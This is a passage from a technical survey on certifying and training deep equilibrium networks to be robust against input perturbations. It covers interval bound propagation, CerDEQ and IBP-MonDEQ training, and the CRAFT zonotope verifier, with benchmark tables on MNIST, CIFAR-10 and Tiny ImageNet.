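Plain IBP took 24 times as long as the refined bounds and certified nothing. The iteration may have settled slowly or not at all, but the paper does not explain the long run time. The failure is not surprising, because NEMON keeps μ∞(W) low by lowering the diagonal entries, which produces the strong self-inhibition that plain IBP handles badly. The comparison shows that plain IBP does not suit NEMON networks, but it could do much better on a network trained for it.

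The gain over the Lipschitz certificate is more general. At the unperturbed input, the solution of the refined embedded network consists of two copies of the layer's equilibrium. Since the embedded network has the same matrix measure as W, widening the input box moves this solution by no more than the Lipschitz estimate for the original layer. Every image that passes the Lipschitz certificate therefore passes the refined one too, even with separate scores, provided both rest on the same scaling factors. The refined bounds can be much tighter because they account for which neurons are inactive for the particular image. They also do not contain the scaling factors, which are needed only to prove convergence, whereas the Lipschitz bound is multiplied by the ratio of the largest factor to the smallest.

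Jafarpour and colleagues found a smaller difference between the two interval methods in their own two-neuron example. The plain iteration converged, with output bounds of [0.03, 1.73] and [0, 2.10]. The refinement tightened these to [0.39, 1.61] and [0.64, 2.03], mainly by raising the lower bounds.

On MNIST, bounding score differences instead of separate scores added 2.2 seconds, or about a quarter, to the run time. Jafarpour and colleagues also attacked the network with projected gradient descent and with a faster method that takes a single gradient step. The share of images that withstood these attacks remained well above the share covered by the best certificate, especially at larger radii. They had trained the network without the bounds, so training had not encouraged weights that would make the box tight.

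## Training equilibrium networks with interval bounds

Certified training computes the bounds for every batch of images and includes them in the loss, which steers the weights towards values that give tighter bounds. For an equilibrium network, the interval iteration must therefore converge for whatever weights the training reaches, and the gradient must pass through the iteration's limit.

### A loss built on the bounds

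Suppose that class i is correct for a training image, and let mⱼ be the lower bound on the score difference yᵢ − yⱼ. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, equals log(1 + Σ exp(yⱼ − yᵢ)), where j runs over the other classes. Replacing the differences with their bounds gives

certified loss = log(1 + Σ exp(−mⱼ))

Cross-entropy falls as any difference grows, so no perturbation in the box can produce a higher loss than this.

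Training on the certified loss alone can be unstable, so Jafarpour and colleagues follow Gowal and colleagues in minimising (1 − κ) times the clean loss plus κ times the certified loss. They begin with ordinary training, then gradually raise κ and the radius ε.

Bounds tighter than boxes take longer to compute and tend to train worse networks. Li and colleagues rule out verifiers such as CRAFT, which Müller and colleagues built for networks trained without bounds, because they would have to run at every training step. Melis and colleagues report that methods based on linear bounds consistently do worse than IBP, and cite an explanation that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise.

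Training also changes how loose the boxes are. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) proves that, in deep linear networks, a small gradient step on the difference between the IBP loss and the clean loss does not lower the ratio of the tightest box's width to the IBP box's width, to first order. The theorem assumes that when the weights change, the tightest widths change by a much smaller proportion than the IBP widths. If the tightest output box is as wide as the input box, a proportional change one fifth as large is small enough.

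### Gradients through the interval fixed point

Stack the lower and upper bounds into one vector v, and the constants c_l and c_u into h. The plain interval equations are then v = σ(Mv + h), where M is the weight matrix of the embedded network. Let D be the diagonal matrix of the activation's slopes at the solution. A small change in the weights changes v by

dv = (I − DM)⁻¹ D(dM v + dh)

This is the shortcut that Bai and colleagues used for ordinary equilibrium layers, applied to twice as many unknowns. Backpropagation does not need the inverse. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the bounds, one solves

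a = g + MᵀDa

and Da is then the gradient with respect to h. Write s for its half that belongs to the lower bounds and t for the half that belongs to the upper bounds. The gradient with respect to a weight Wᵢⱼ is

- sᵢlⱼ + tᵢuⱼ if Wᵢⱼ is positive
- sᵢuⱼ + tᵢlⱼ if Wᵢⱼ is negative

since a negative weight swaps the bounds. The equation for a is itself a fixed-point equation. Because the entries of D lie between 0 and 1, repeating a ← g + MᵀDa converges whenever ρ(|W|) is below 1, the same condition that makes the bounds converge.

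To see what the certified loss does to the weights, suppose that all the bounds are positive and that every input coordinate may move by ε. The radius of the state box is then

r = (I − |W|)⁻¹|U| ε𝟏

and increasing the absolute value of any weight can only increase it. The certified loss therefore pushes the weights towards zero, while the clean loss may push the other way.

Training on the plain interval bounds can push the weights in the wrong direction. The neuron z = ReLU(−0.5z + x), with x near 1, has a true radius of ε/1.5 ≈ 0.67ε, and stronger negative feedback would reduce it further. The plain interval bounds give a radius of ε/(1 − 0.5) = 2ε, which grows as the feedback gets stronger, so training on them weakens feedback that makes the neuron more robust. The refined bounds give the exact radius here, so their gradient has the right sign.

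Solving for a takes about as much work as another forward pass through the embedded network. Li and colleagues reduce this work with phantom gradients, which approximate the solution by a few damped steps. They compared this with a full solve by Anderson's method in short runs on CIFAR-10, and the approximation did little harm, at least in this model. Certified accuracy was 32.79% with phantom gradients and 32.47% with the full solve, while clean accuracy was 46.57% and 47.16%, respectively.

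### IBP-MonDEQ

Wei and Kolter published the first interval-trained equilibrium layer, IBP-MonDEQ. Its bounds solve the plain interval equations, and its weights are parameterised so that these equations always have exactly one solution. They interpret this solution as the result of applying IBP to an infinitely deep network with shared weights. IBP usually becomes unstable as networks get deeper, so the existence of this limit is notable.

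Winston and Kolter's monDEQ parameterisation does not provide this guarantee by itself, even when the input is unperturbed. For the earlier ReLU neuron with feedback weight −5 and c = 1, the interval equations have the correct solution l = u = 1/6, but they also hold for l = 0, u = 1 and for l = 1, u = 0.

Imposing the monotone condition on the embedded network as well removes the extra solutions. In the coordinates of centre and radius, M acts as W on the centre and as |W| on the radius, and this change of coordinates preserves the condition. One therefore needs, for every vector d,

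d·(I − |W|)d ≥ m‖d‖²

together with the same inequality for W. The inequality for |W| implies the one for W, because d·Wd cannot exceed the value that |W| gives when every entry of d is replaced by its absolute value. Existence and uniqueness of the bounds then follow as they do for an ordinary monDEQ.

This stricter condition removes the main advantage of monDEQs. If d is an eigenvector of |W| with eigenvalue ρ(|W|), the inequality becomes ρ(|W|) ≤ 1 − m. Plain iteration would therefore converge too, and strong negative feedback is no longer possible. With ReLU, no other parameterisation can avoid this restriction because, by the determinant argument for the embedded network, the plain interval equations of a well-posed layer have exactly one solution for all constants only if ρ(|W|) is below 1.

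Wei and Kolter describe the certified robustness of their models as comparable to that of feedforward networks of similar size. For CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, Li and colleagues list a certified error of 66.87% for IBP-MonDEQ after 280 epochs (passes through the training images), which is a certified accuracy of 33.13%. They also list results for a seven-layer convolutional network, CNN-7, under five training methods published between 2018 and 2021. Its certified accuracy rose from 31.56% with the method of Gowal and colleagues to 33.59% with a method from 2020 and 34.97% with one from 2021. IBP-MonDEQ's accuracy is within this range, though the networks may differ in size.

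### CerDEQ: orthogonal weights, scaled down

CerDEQ, which Li and colleagues developed at about the same time, uses contraction instead of the monotone condition. The embedded network contracts in the Euclidean norm if

max(‖W‖, ‖|W|‖) < 1

The maximum is always ‖|W|‖, because replacing the entries of W with their absolute values never lowers its norm. The condition is stricter than ρ(|W|) < 1, since a matrix's spectral radius never exceeds its norm.

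Dividing W by ‖|W|‖ after each update would enforce this constraint, but it would not change the ratios between the singular values of W, which are the factors by which W stretches a set of perpendicular directions. Li and colleagues found that many singular values became negligible compared with the largest during training, some below a ten-thousandth of it. The layer then behaves as if it had fewer neurons.

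CerDEQ prevents this by replacing W after each update with approximately the nearest orthogonal matrix, whose singular values are all 1. The procedure, Björck orthogonalisation, first scales the matrix so that no singular value exceeds 1, and then applies a polynomial that acts on each singular value s as

s ← (15/8)s − (5/4)s³ + (3/8)s⁵

A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.79, then 0.98, then 1.00. CerDEQ runs five such steps.

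An orthogonal matrix does not by itself satisfy the condition, because ‖|W|‖ can be as large as √n when each neuron receives n inputs from the state. CerDEQ therefore divides the matrix by √n. Each row then has length 1/√n, so the absolute values of its entries add up to at most 1. CerDEQ also multiplies each channel by a learned factor between 0 and 1, which brings the sum strictly below 1. For a convolution, n is the number of input channels times the number of positions in the kernel, the small window that moves over the image.

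The initial values of U matter as well, because boxes that are already wide when training starts make it unstable. In a layer with random weights, ReLU halves the average width of an interval. The average width of the state therefore follows

w ← ½|W|w + ½w(c)

where w(c) is the average width of Ux + b. Since no row of |W| sums to more than 1, the limit is at most w(c). If each neuron has k inputs through U, and the entries of U come from a normal distribution with mean zero, a standard deviation of √(π/2)/k makes w(c) equal to the average input width. The layer then does not widen boxes on average. The matching rule for a feedforward ReLU layer, from a 2021 method called Fast-IBP, allows weights twice as large, since no feedback adds to the width. Over the first five epochs, CerDEQ's bounds were tighter with the new initialisation than with that of Fast-IBP.

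The rest of the training follows Fast-IBP. The certified loss has four times the weight of the clean loss, and ε rises over the first 40 epochs of a 70-epoch run or the first 90 of a 200-epoch run. While ε rises, two extra terms penalise growth in the bounds and a decline in active neurons, and their weight falls to zero as ε reaches its target. Li and colleagues apply batch normalisation, which rescales values using averages over the current batch, to Ux. They do not apply it to the state because the state's averages are unavailable while the bounds are still converging.

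### Results on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet

For CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues stacked three equilibrium layers, two convolutional and one fully connected, and set the number of channels to match CNN-7's parameter count. They trained all the feedforward networks with Fast-IBP. The table gives means over five runs at radius 8/255. Wide ResNet and ResNeXt are larger architectures that usually beat plain convolutional networks in ordinary training.

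| Network | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Certified error | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 70 | 43.36% | 68.81% | 31.19% |
| CerDEQ | 70 | 46.57% | 67.21% | 32.79% |
| CNN-7 | 200 | 48.28% | 65.58% | 34.42% |
| Wide ResNet | 200 | 48.05% | 65.91% | 34.09% |
| ResNeXt | 200 | 46.32% | 66.91% | 33.09% |
| CerDEQ | 200 | 49.66% | 64.98% | 35.02% |

CerDEQ's best run had a certified error of 64.72%. Its mean certified error was 1.9 points lower than the figure for IBP-MonDEQ, and CerDEQ trained for fewer epochs, but the models differ in architecture and training tricks as well as in their conditions on W.

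After 200 epochs, CerDEQ leads CNN-7 by 0.6 points. Li and colleagues give spreads of about 0.25. If these are standard deviations over the five runs, the lead is nearly four standard errors and unlikely to be chance. But it is small compared with the 3.4 points that better training methods had added to CNN-7 in three years. After 70 epochs the lead was 1.6 points, so part of CerDEQ's advantage is that it learns faster.

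Results were similar on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. CerDEQ's certified accuracy was 17.84% at radius 1/255, against 17.64% for CNN-7, and 5.55% at 8/255, against 4.56%. Li and colleagues call the gain at 8/255 an improvement of nearly 20%, but that figure is relative, and the absolute gain is about one percentage point. The ℓ∞-dist net, a network built from neurons that measure distances, reached 5.78% at 8/255, but its clean accuracy was lower than CerDEQ's (11.01% against 12.02%) and it needed thousands of training epochs rather than 80.

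An epoch on Tiny ImageNet took up to 877 seconds for CerDEQ, compared with up to 450 seconds for Wide ResNet and up to 650 for ResNeXt, both trained with Fast-IBP. Li and colleagues attribute the extra time to solving for the equilibrium and to the orthogonalisation. They give no time for CNN-7, the strongest of the feedforward networks.

### Does the equilibrium explain the gain?

Li and colleagues conclude that equilibrium models suit certified training better than feedforward ones. They argue that a feedforward network needs many layers to represent complicated functions, but each layer widens the box, while an equilibrium layer is infinitely deep and its box converges. In their experiments, the certified accuracy of convolutional networks fell as depth increased from five to ten layers. The width of the bounds also grew rapidly with the number of layers in a plain CNN, but levelled off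 over successive iterations in CerDEQ.

However, the constraint on W guaranteed that the bounds would converge. The plot compares layers with unconstrained weights to iterations whose weights the constraint makes small. Even if the bounds converge within each layer, the whole network's box can still grow, because U can widen it at each of the three layers. In the first five epochs, CerDEQ's final bounds were still about 45 to 85 times as wide as the input box.

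Under this constraint, the infinite depth has little effect in practice, and CerDEQ is close to an ordinary network with three layers. After the scaling by √n, ‖W‖ is at most 1/√n. The equilibrium z = ReLU(Wz + Ux + b) therefore differs from ReLU(Ux + b), the output of an ordinary layer, by at most ‖z‖/√n in Euclidean norm. The fully connected layer in CerDEQ has about 700 neurons, so the difference is at most about 4% of ‖z‖. For a convolutional layer with 64 channels, the bound is 12.5%.

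The constraint has to be this severe because the bounds are boxes. With 700 neurons and a typical orthogonal matrix, the rows of |W| sum to about 0.8 after scaling, so the feedback appears about 20 times as strong in the interval computation as it can truly be. A random orthogonal matrix widens a box by this factor, which is √(2n/π) for n neurons. In a wide layer, plain interval bounds can converge if the feedback is weak or if its positive and negative terms rarely cancel. Orthogonal weights rule out the second option, because the rows of a dense orthogonal matrix need mixed signs to be perpendicular.

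The ablations point the same way. Li and colleagues trained equilibrium networks for 70 epochs with three ways of keeping the weights small.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, weight normalisation | 43.66% | 30.16% |
| Equilibrium, spectral normalisation | 42.57% | 31.34% |
| Equilibrium, orthogonal weights (CerDEQ) | 46.57% | 32.79% |
| CNN-7 | 43.36% | 31.19% |

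Spectral normalisation divides W by a norm, and weight normalisation rescales its rows. With either, the equilibrium network did about as well as CNN-7 or worse. An equilibrium layer alone therefore gives no advantage in certified training, and CerDEQ's gain depends on orthogonalisation. Adding Jacobian regularisation, which penalises the derivatives of the update, changed certified accuracy by only 0.1 points.

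In a separate 200-epoch comparison, orthogonalisation lowered the feedforward CNN's clean accuracy from 47.27% to 30.41% and its certified accuracy from 33.25% to 28.34%. Li and colleagues take this as evidence for equilibrium models, since CerDEQ does well despite the constraint. But CerDEQ constrains only the feedback weights W and leaves U free. A feedforward network has no feedback weights, so the constraint applies to the weights that do all its computation. Training CerDEQ with W set to zero would be a more direct test. If certified accuracy stayed the same, the gain would come from the shallow architecture and the free weights in U.

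### Training with the refined bounds

Jafarpour and colleagues use the refined bounds in the loss instead of the plain ones. The layer then only has to satisfy μ∞(W) < 1 for some scaling factors, which permits strong self-inhibition. They ensure this with the NEMON construction, which keeps μ∞(W) at or below a chosen γ. The scaling factors are trained along with the weights.

The network had 100 neurons and was trained on MNIST for 40 epochs with γ = 0. The first ten epochs used only the clean loss, and the next ten gradually raised ε to 0.1 and κ to 0.75. The trained network had 83.13% certified accuracy at radius 0.1 and 85.84% accuracy under a projected gradient descent attack. The same architecture trained without the bounds had 0% certified accuracy and 8.04% accuracy under attack.

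Training with bounds therefore made the network more robust and the boxes tight enough to prove most of that robustness. Only 2.7% of the test images withstood the attack but had no certificate. An epoch took 23.9 seconds on average, compared with 9.8 seconds for a method that penalises only an upper bound on the network's sensitivity. Jafarpour and colleagues found that the faster method produced less accurate and less robust networks.

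They also compare implicit and feedforward networks in theory. A feedforward network can be written as an equilibrium equation with all its weights above the diagonal of W. Scaling factors of δ, δ², δ³ and so on for successive layers then multiply every block of weights by δ, so a small δ brings μ∞(W) below 1. The equilibrium networks that meet the condition therefore include every feedforward network with the same total number of neurons. Since the refined bounds of such a network are its IBP bounds, the lowest certified loss that equilibrium networks can reach is no higher than that of these feedforward networks, though training may fail to find the weights that reach it. The argument does not apply to a single CerDEQ layer, because a matrix with entries only above the diagonal has no inverse and so cannot be orthogonal.

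The MNIST experiment does not test this advantage. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, seven-layer networks trained with IBP now reach 98.26% certified accuracy at the same radius, but they are much larger and use convolutions. A fair test would compare feedforward and equilibrium networks of equal size, trained and tuned with equal effort.

### Where the 2022 results stand

Melis and colleagues collected the leading deterministic results in June 2026. The table compares them with CerDEQ's best run on CIFAR-10 and its reported run on Tiny ImageNet.

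| Method | CIFAR-10, 8/255: clean | Certified | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255: clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CerDEQ (2022) | 50.03% | 35.28% | 26.49% | 17.84% |
| IBP, retuned | 48.51% | 35.28% | 26.77% | 19.82% |
| MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 35.41% | 35.97% | 27.73% |
| CC-Dist | 55.13% | 35.52% | 43.78% | 27.88% |
| AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% | 40.06% | 28.19% |
| SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% | 25.69% | 18.18% |

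All the rows between CerDEQ and SortNet use a seven-layer convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, retuning plain IBP on this network matched CerDEQ's certified accuracy to the second decimal, but with 1.5 points less clean accuracy. The newer methods add at most 0.56 points of certified accuracy but up to five points of clean accuracy. According to Kaulen and colleagues, certified accuracy at larger radii has improved only marginally since IBP training began, and the methods perform similarly when tuned equally well. CerDEQ is therefore still near the level of ordinary ReLU networks at 8/255.

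SortNet is well ahead because its architecture prevents any output from changing by more than the largest change in an input coordinate. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), which introduced CC-Dist, calls such Lipschitz-based methods the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" for this dataset and radius. The newer ReLU results rely on verifiers that split hard cases into branches, and such a verifier might certify more of CerDEQ's images too. But it could not lift CerDEQ to SortNet's level, because CerDEQ's accuracy under attack was 37.9%, which is an upper limit on what any verifier could prove.

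On Tiny ImageNet at radius 1/255, CerDEQ is now more than ten points behind methods that mix the certified loss with a loss on attacked images. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses. CC-Dist and AD-CERT also train the network to imitate a second network that resists attacks but is hard to certify. These losses do not require a feedforward network, so they could also be used to train an equilibrium model, but each attack step would require computing a new equilibrium and a gradient through it.

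Nobody appears to have published an interval-trained equilibrium network that improves on CerDEQ. *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models* (2024) argues that IBP usually certifies only small radii because errors accumulate in deep networks. If an equilibrium layer's bounds converge, its accumulated error has a limit, but the restrictions that ensure convergence have their own drawbacks. Other recent work has different goals. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* restricts the weights to guarantee that the forward and backward passes converge, and achieves up to a 4.75-fold speedup on CIFAR-10 with a minor loss of accuracy. *Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks* (2026) guarantees that an algorithm computes the equilibrium and fits the training targets to a chosen precision, but this does not certify robustness to perturbed inputs.

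## Certifying equilibrium networks with zonotopes

CerDEQ and IBP-MonDEQ make their interval bounds converge by restricting the weights, which removes most of the feedback that distinguishes an equilibrium layer from an ordinary one. Müller and colleagues' verifier, CRAFT, works on monDEQs trained without any bounds. It runs the layer's solver on zonotopes, which record how the neurons vary together, until it reaches a set that provably contains every equilibrium.

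### Only the final states matter

A solver is a loop that runs until the state stops changing. The standard way to bound a loop in program analysis is Kleene iteration. Each pass applies the loop body to the current set of states, then joins the result with the old set, replacing both with one set that contains them. The iteration stops when a pass adds nothing new. The final set therefore covers every state the program can be in at the start of a pass, including the intermediate ones.

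For an equilibrium layer, this loses precision unnecessarily. In the two-neuron example of Müller and colleagues, the solver starts at zero, where the output z₁ − z₂ is also zero, so no set that contains the starting state is enough to prove that the output is positive. They also tried running the first two steps separately and joining only from then on, but the output range still included zero. Every true state from the second step onwards has a positive output, so the join caused the failure. It encloses the union in a single zonotope, and the next pass starts from this larger set.

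A loop that computes square roots shows how large the loss can be. For inputs between 16 and 20, the exact roots lie in [4, 4.472]. CRAFT's method, which never joins, gave [3.983, 4.493], and Kleene iteration gave [3.738, 4.520]. For inputs between 16 and 25, CRAFT's method gave [3.887, 5.104], while Kleene iteration diverged and gave [0, ∞).

These bounds apply to the exact roots, but a real program stops slightly before reaching them. Müller and colleagues prove that with a stopping threshold of 10⁻⁸, the loop's variable, which approximates 1/√x, is off by less than 10⁻⁴. Including this error widens the first range only to [3.982, 4.495]. For equilibrium networks, CRAFT certifies the exact equilibrium, which does not depend on the choice of solver.

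### When a step lands inside the previous set

A sound bounding step takes a set of states S and the input box and computes a set S′. By the containment theorem, if S′ lies inside S, then S′ contains the equilibrium of every allowed input.

To see why, fix an input x. Soundness means that the exact solver step for x takes every state in S to a state in S′. Since S′ is part of S, the step also maps S′ into itself, so a solver that starts in S′ never leaves it. The solver converges to the equilibrium, and S′ includes its boundary, so the equilibrium lies in S′.

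The proof requires the bounding step to cover every pairing of an allowed input with a state in S. Zonotopes can violate this requirement because their error variables can link each state to the input that produced it. Take the update z ← −0.5z + x with x in [−1, 1], and start from zero. After one step z is x, and after two steps it is 0.5x. The second range, [−0.5, 0.5], lies inside the first, so the test passes, yet the equilibria x/1.5 extend to ±0.67. Pairing every z in [−1, 1] with every x in the second step would give [−1.5, 1.5], and the test would fail. CRAFT avoids this error by rewriting the state in terms of new error variables, which have no link to the input, before the step it tests.

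The first set that passes the test is often loose, but a second theorem, on preservation, allows CRAFT to tighten it. If a set contains all the equilibria, applying any further sound step gives a set that also contains them, because the exact step maps each equilibrium to itself. The later sets need not be nested, and they may again keep track of the input.

### A zonotope with a box attached

CRAFT stores the set of states as

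c + Ae + f, with |eⱼ| ≤ 1 and |fᵢ| ≤ rᵢ

The vector c is the centre, the columns of the matrix A are the segments of a zonotope, and r holds the radii of an added box. Müller and colleagues call this a CH-Zonotope, for "containing hybrid". The hybrid zonotopes that Zhang and Xu use for recurrent networks have two-valued coefficients instead of the added box.

A linear map W turns c into Wc and A into WA. It would also tilt the box, so CRAFT first converts each side of the box into a column of A. For an undecided ReLU, CRAFT normally uses the same two parallel lines as Lin and Hong. It takes the line halfway between them and puts the remaining error, at most half the gap, into the box. This adds no column to A because the error affects only one neuron.

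Each linear map still adds up to n columns for n neurons, so L steps with an ordinary zonotope would take time proportional to L²n³. CRAFT regularly reduces the columns to n. It chooses an invertible matrix B, writes each column of A as a combination of the columns of B, and adds up the absolute values of the coefficients:

k = |B⁻¹A|𝟏

Each new segment is a column of B multiplied by the corresponding entry of k. Lohner's method computes its new radii in the same way, but takes its frame from a QR factorisation. CRAFT uses the principal directions of A's columns, which are the perpendicular directions along which the columns spread the most. This reduces the time for L steps to Ln³.

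The reduction enlarges the set, but the solver's later steps remove most of the enlargement. Müller and colleagues repeated CRAFT's runs with ordinary zonotopes and no reductions, and found no property that ordinary zonotopes would have proved but CRAFT missed. The ordinary-zonotope runs took almost five times as long on a 40-neuron network, even though they also skipped the containment tests.

### Testing containment cheaply

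Suppose that the outer set has centre c, an invertible matrix A and box radii r, and that the inner set has c′, A′ and r′. First compute how far the outer box fails to cover the inner box and the shift between the centres:

d = max(0, |c′ − c| + r′ − r)

The inner set is contained if every entry of

|A⁻¹A′|𝟏 + |A⁻¹|d

is at most 1. The inner matrix A′ may have any number of columns.

This test is exact when both boxes are empty and the centres coincide. The outer set is then a parallelepiped, the set of points x with |A⁻¹(x − c)| ≤ 1 in every coordinate, and the test finds the largest value of each coordinate of |A⁻¹(x − c)| over the inner set. With boxes, the test can fail even when the outer set contains the inner one. For example, let the outer set be a square of radius 2, with A = I and r = (1, 1), and let the inner set be a square of radius 1.5 with the same centre, with A′ = 1.5I and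 no box. The test gives 1.5 and fails because it never uses spare room in the outer box to cover the inner zonotope.

Deciding exactly whether one general zonotope contains another is co-NP-complete, so no efficient algorithm is expected to exist. *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (Sadraddini and Tedrake, 2019) gives a sufficient test that uses a linear program to search for a way to write the inner zonotope's segments as combinations of the outer one's with small enough coefficients. If A is invertible, there is only one way to write these combinations, so CRAFT needs no search. Its test takes on the order of n³ operations, compared with about n⁶ for the linear program.

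Müller and colleagues compared CRAFT's test with the linear program on sets from the 40-neuron network. CRAFT's test was on average 1.8% less precise, measured by how much one could enlarge the inner set before the linear program also failed, but it was more than 10,000 times as fast. A single linear program took over 500 seconds on average, and certifying one image takes hundreds of tests.

Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff (2024), in *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes*, later proved a bound on the error of the linear program, whose accuracy users had known only from experience. According to Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling*, the linear program's answer is off by at most a factor proportional to the square root of the number of segments. Their algorithm lowers this factor to the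 order of √(n/log n) in n dimensions, and no polynomial-time method can do better if it can only test whether given points belong to the outer set. Both guarantees are worst-case bounds, much weaker than the accuracy that Müller and colleagues measured. The new algorithm is also less suited to certification, because it samples points of the inner set and looks for one outside the outer set. If it finds none, containment up to the stated factor is very likely but not proved.

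### Enlarging the set to make it shrink

CRAFT starts from a single point, the equilibrium of the unperturbed input. The sets then grow towards the true set of equilibria from inside, so a new set usually does not fit in the previous one, however accurate the bounds are. CRAFT therefore enlarges the set before the step it tests, multiplying the length of each segment by slightly more than 1 and adding a small constant. Enlarging a set that contains the equilibria is harmless, and it leaves excess width for a contracting solver to remove.

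In the two-neuron example, one solver step turns an upright square of radius r around the equilibrium (0.123, 0.085) into a set that fits in a square of radius 0.6r + 0.01. Without enlargement, the radii are 0, 0.01, 0.016, 0.0196 and so on, rising towards 0.025, and the test never succeeds. Now let CRAFT add 0.01 before each step, its usual constant. The first square has radius 0.01, and the step gives 0.016, which is too large. Adding 0.01 again makes 0.026, and the next step gives 0.0256. This fits, so the square of radius 0.0256 contains all the equilibria. (CRAFT also multiplies the lengths by 1.001, which changes nothing here.)

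A box can also get this far, but boxes and zonotopes differ in the tightening stage. The table shows the range of z₁ − z₂ after further steps from the square of radius 0.026. The zonotope uses the same two error variables for the input at every step.

| Further steps | Box | Zonotope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [−0.0135, 0.0905] | [−0.0135, 0.0905] |
| 1 | [−0.0127, 0.0897] | [0.0025, 0.0745] |
| 2 | [−0.0123, 0.0892] | [0.0100, 0.0669] |
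| 3 | [−0.0120, 0.0889] | [0.0133, 0.0636] |
| 4 | [−0.0118, 0.0887] | [0.0147, 0.0622] |
| Limit | [−0.0115, 0.0885] | [0.0154, 0.0615] |

The zonotope certifies class 1 after one step, but the box never does. Both ReLUs stay active throughout, so the zonotope makes no approximation and its limit is the exact range. The true equilibria fill a square tilted by about 34°, and z₁ − z₂ varies much less over this square than over the upright box around it. Letting the input change from step to step would barely change the limit, so nearly all of the gain comes from tracking how the two neurons vary together.

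### One solver to find the set, another to tighten it

CRAFT usually runs Peaceman-Rachford splitting until the containment test succeeds and then switches to forward-backward splitting. It starts with Peaceman-Rachford because that method allows a wider choice of step size α. On a network with 87 neurons, forward-backward splitting is guaranteed to converge only for α below 0.0125, but its sets passed the containment test only in a narrow range of α outside that limit. Peaceman-Rachford has no such limit, and its sets passed the test over a wide range of α. It also contracts faster, with a best guaranteed factor of about 0.80 per step on this network (m = 20 and L ≈ 57), compared with 0.94 for forward-backward.

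Once CRAFT has a valid set, forward-backward splitting is more flexible than Peaceman-Rachford because α can change between steps. Peaceman-Rachford carries an auxiliary vector u whose limit depends on α, so changing α partway would invalidate the bounds on u. Forward-backward splitting has no such vector, and Müller and colleagues prove that, with ReLU, its step leaves every equilibrium unchanged for α between 0 and 1. The same argument covers larger values. CRAFT can therefore search for the α that gives the best margin for each image, including values for which the solver might not converge.

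Müller and colleagues warn that containment found by forward-backward splitting proves nothing formally outside the range where convergence is guaranteed, because their theorem assumes convergence. A test that compares two consecutive sets doesn't need that assumption, since Brouwer's theorem gives a fixed point of the step inside any zonotope that the step maps into itself, and a monDEQ has only one. Convergence does matter for CRAFT, which compares each new set with the ten most recent reduced sets, and these lie several steps back. For example, plain iteration of the earlier network with strong self-inhibition alternated between (0, 0) and (1, 1), so two steps map the set containing only (0, 0) into itself even though the equilibrium is elsewhere.

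### Certified images by network

Müller and colleagues tested CRAFT on the first 100 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The networks had 40 to 800 neurons in the equilibrium layer. The attack column in the table gives the number of images on which a strong gradient attack failed. Times are averages per correctly classified image.

| Network | ε | Correct | Withstood attack | Certified | Seconds |
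|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 40 neurons | 0.05 | 99 | 70 | 36 | 17.2 |
| MNIST, 87 neurons | 0.05 | 99 | 75 | 30 | 15.8 |
| MNIST, 100 neurons | 0.05 | 96 | 73 | 24 | 13.2 |
| MNIST, 200 neurons | 0.05 | 99 | 80 | 26 | 14.0 |
| MNIST, convolutional (648) | 0.05 | 97 | 80 | 68 | 22.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 200 neurons | 2/255 | 63 | 36 | 22 | 16.8 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional (800) | 2/255 | 55 | 32 | 29 | 41.1 |

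CRAFT found a set containing all the equilibria for every image, including the misclassified ones. Where certification failed, therefore, either the final bounds were too loose or the network really is vulnerable near that image.

The convolutional networks were the largest and also the easiest to certify, which surprised Müller and colleagues. For these networks, CRAFT certified 85% of the MNIST images and 91% of the CIFAR-10 images that withstood the attack. For the fully connected MNIST networks, it certified between a third and a half. Each network was tested on 100 images, so differences of a few images between the fully connected networks mean little.

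The CIFAR-10 networks are not strong classifiers. The convolutional one labelled 55 of 100 images correctly, and CRAFT certified 29. The IBP-trained feedforward network of Melis and colleagues has more than twice that certified accuracy at the same radius. Müller and colleagues trained their networks for only ten epochs and did nothing to make them robust.

### CRAFT against SemiSDP

*Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification* (Chen, Lasserre and colleagues, 2021) introduced SemiSDP, the most precise earlier verifier for monDEQs. SemiSDP bounds the scores with semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices, and its solver could not handle more than 87 neurons. Müller and colleagues therefore compared the verifiers on their two smallest MNIST networks, one of which came from Chen and colleagues.

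| Neurons | ε | Withstood attack | SemiSDP certified | SemiSDP seconds | CRAFT certified | CRAFT seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.01 | 98 | 98 | 401.5 | 98 | 0.97 |
| 40 | 0.02 | 95 | 88 | 357.7 | 94 | 8.82 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 70 | 18 | 196.4 | 36 | 17.19 |
| 40 | 0.07 | 29 | 5 | 121.0 | 8 | 21.25 |
| 40 | 0.10 | 10 | 0 | 63.0 | 0 | 12.88 |
| 87 | 0.01 | 99 | 98 | 1388.1 | 99 | 1.40 |
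| 87 | 0.02 | 98 | 92 | 1186.8 | 98 | 2.66 |
| 87 | 0.05 | 75 | 24 | 599.9 | 30 | 15.75 |
| 87 | 0.07 | 42 | 5 | 387.6 | 5 | 14.53 |
| 87 | 0.10 | 8 | 0 | 214.5 | 0 | 9.75 |

CRAFT never certified fewer images than SemiSDP, and at ε = 0.05 on the smaller network it certified twice as many. The claimed gain of about 25% in certified accuracy matches the increase from 24 to 30 images on the larger network at the same radius.

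The speed advantage depends heavily on the radius. At ε = 0.01, CRAFT was about 410 times as fast on the smaller network and 990 times as fast on the larger. At ε = 0.10, it was only 5 and 22 times as fast, and neither verifier certified anything. The abstract's figure of "two orders of magnitude" is roughly right for small perturbations on the larger network but too high for large perturbations.

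### Aircraft collision avoidance

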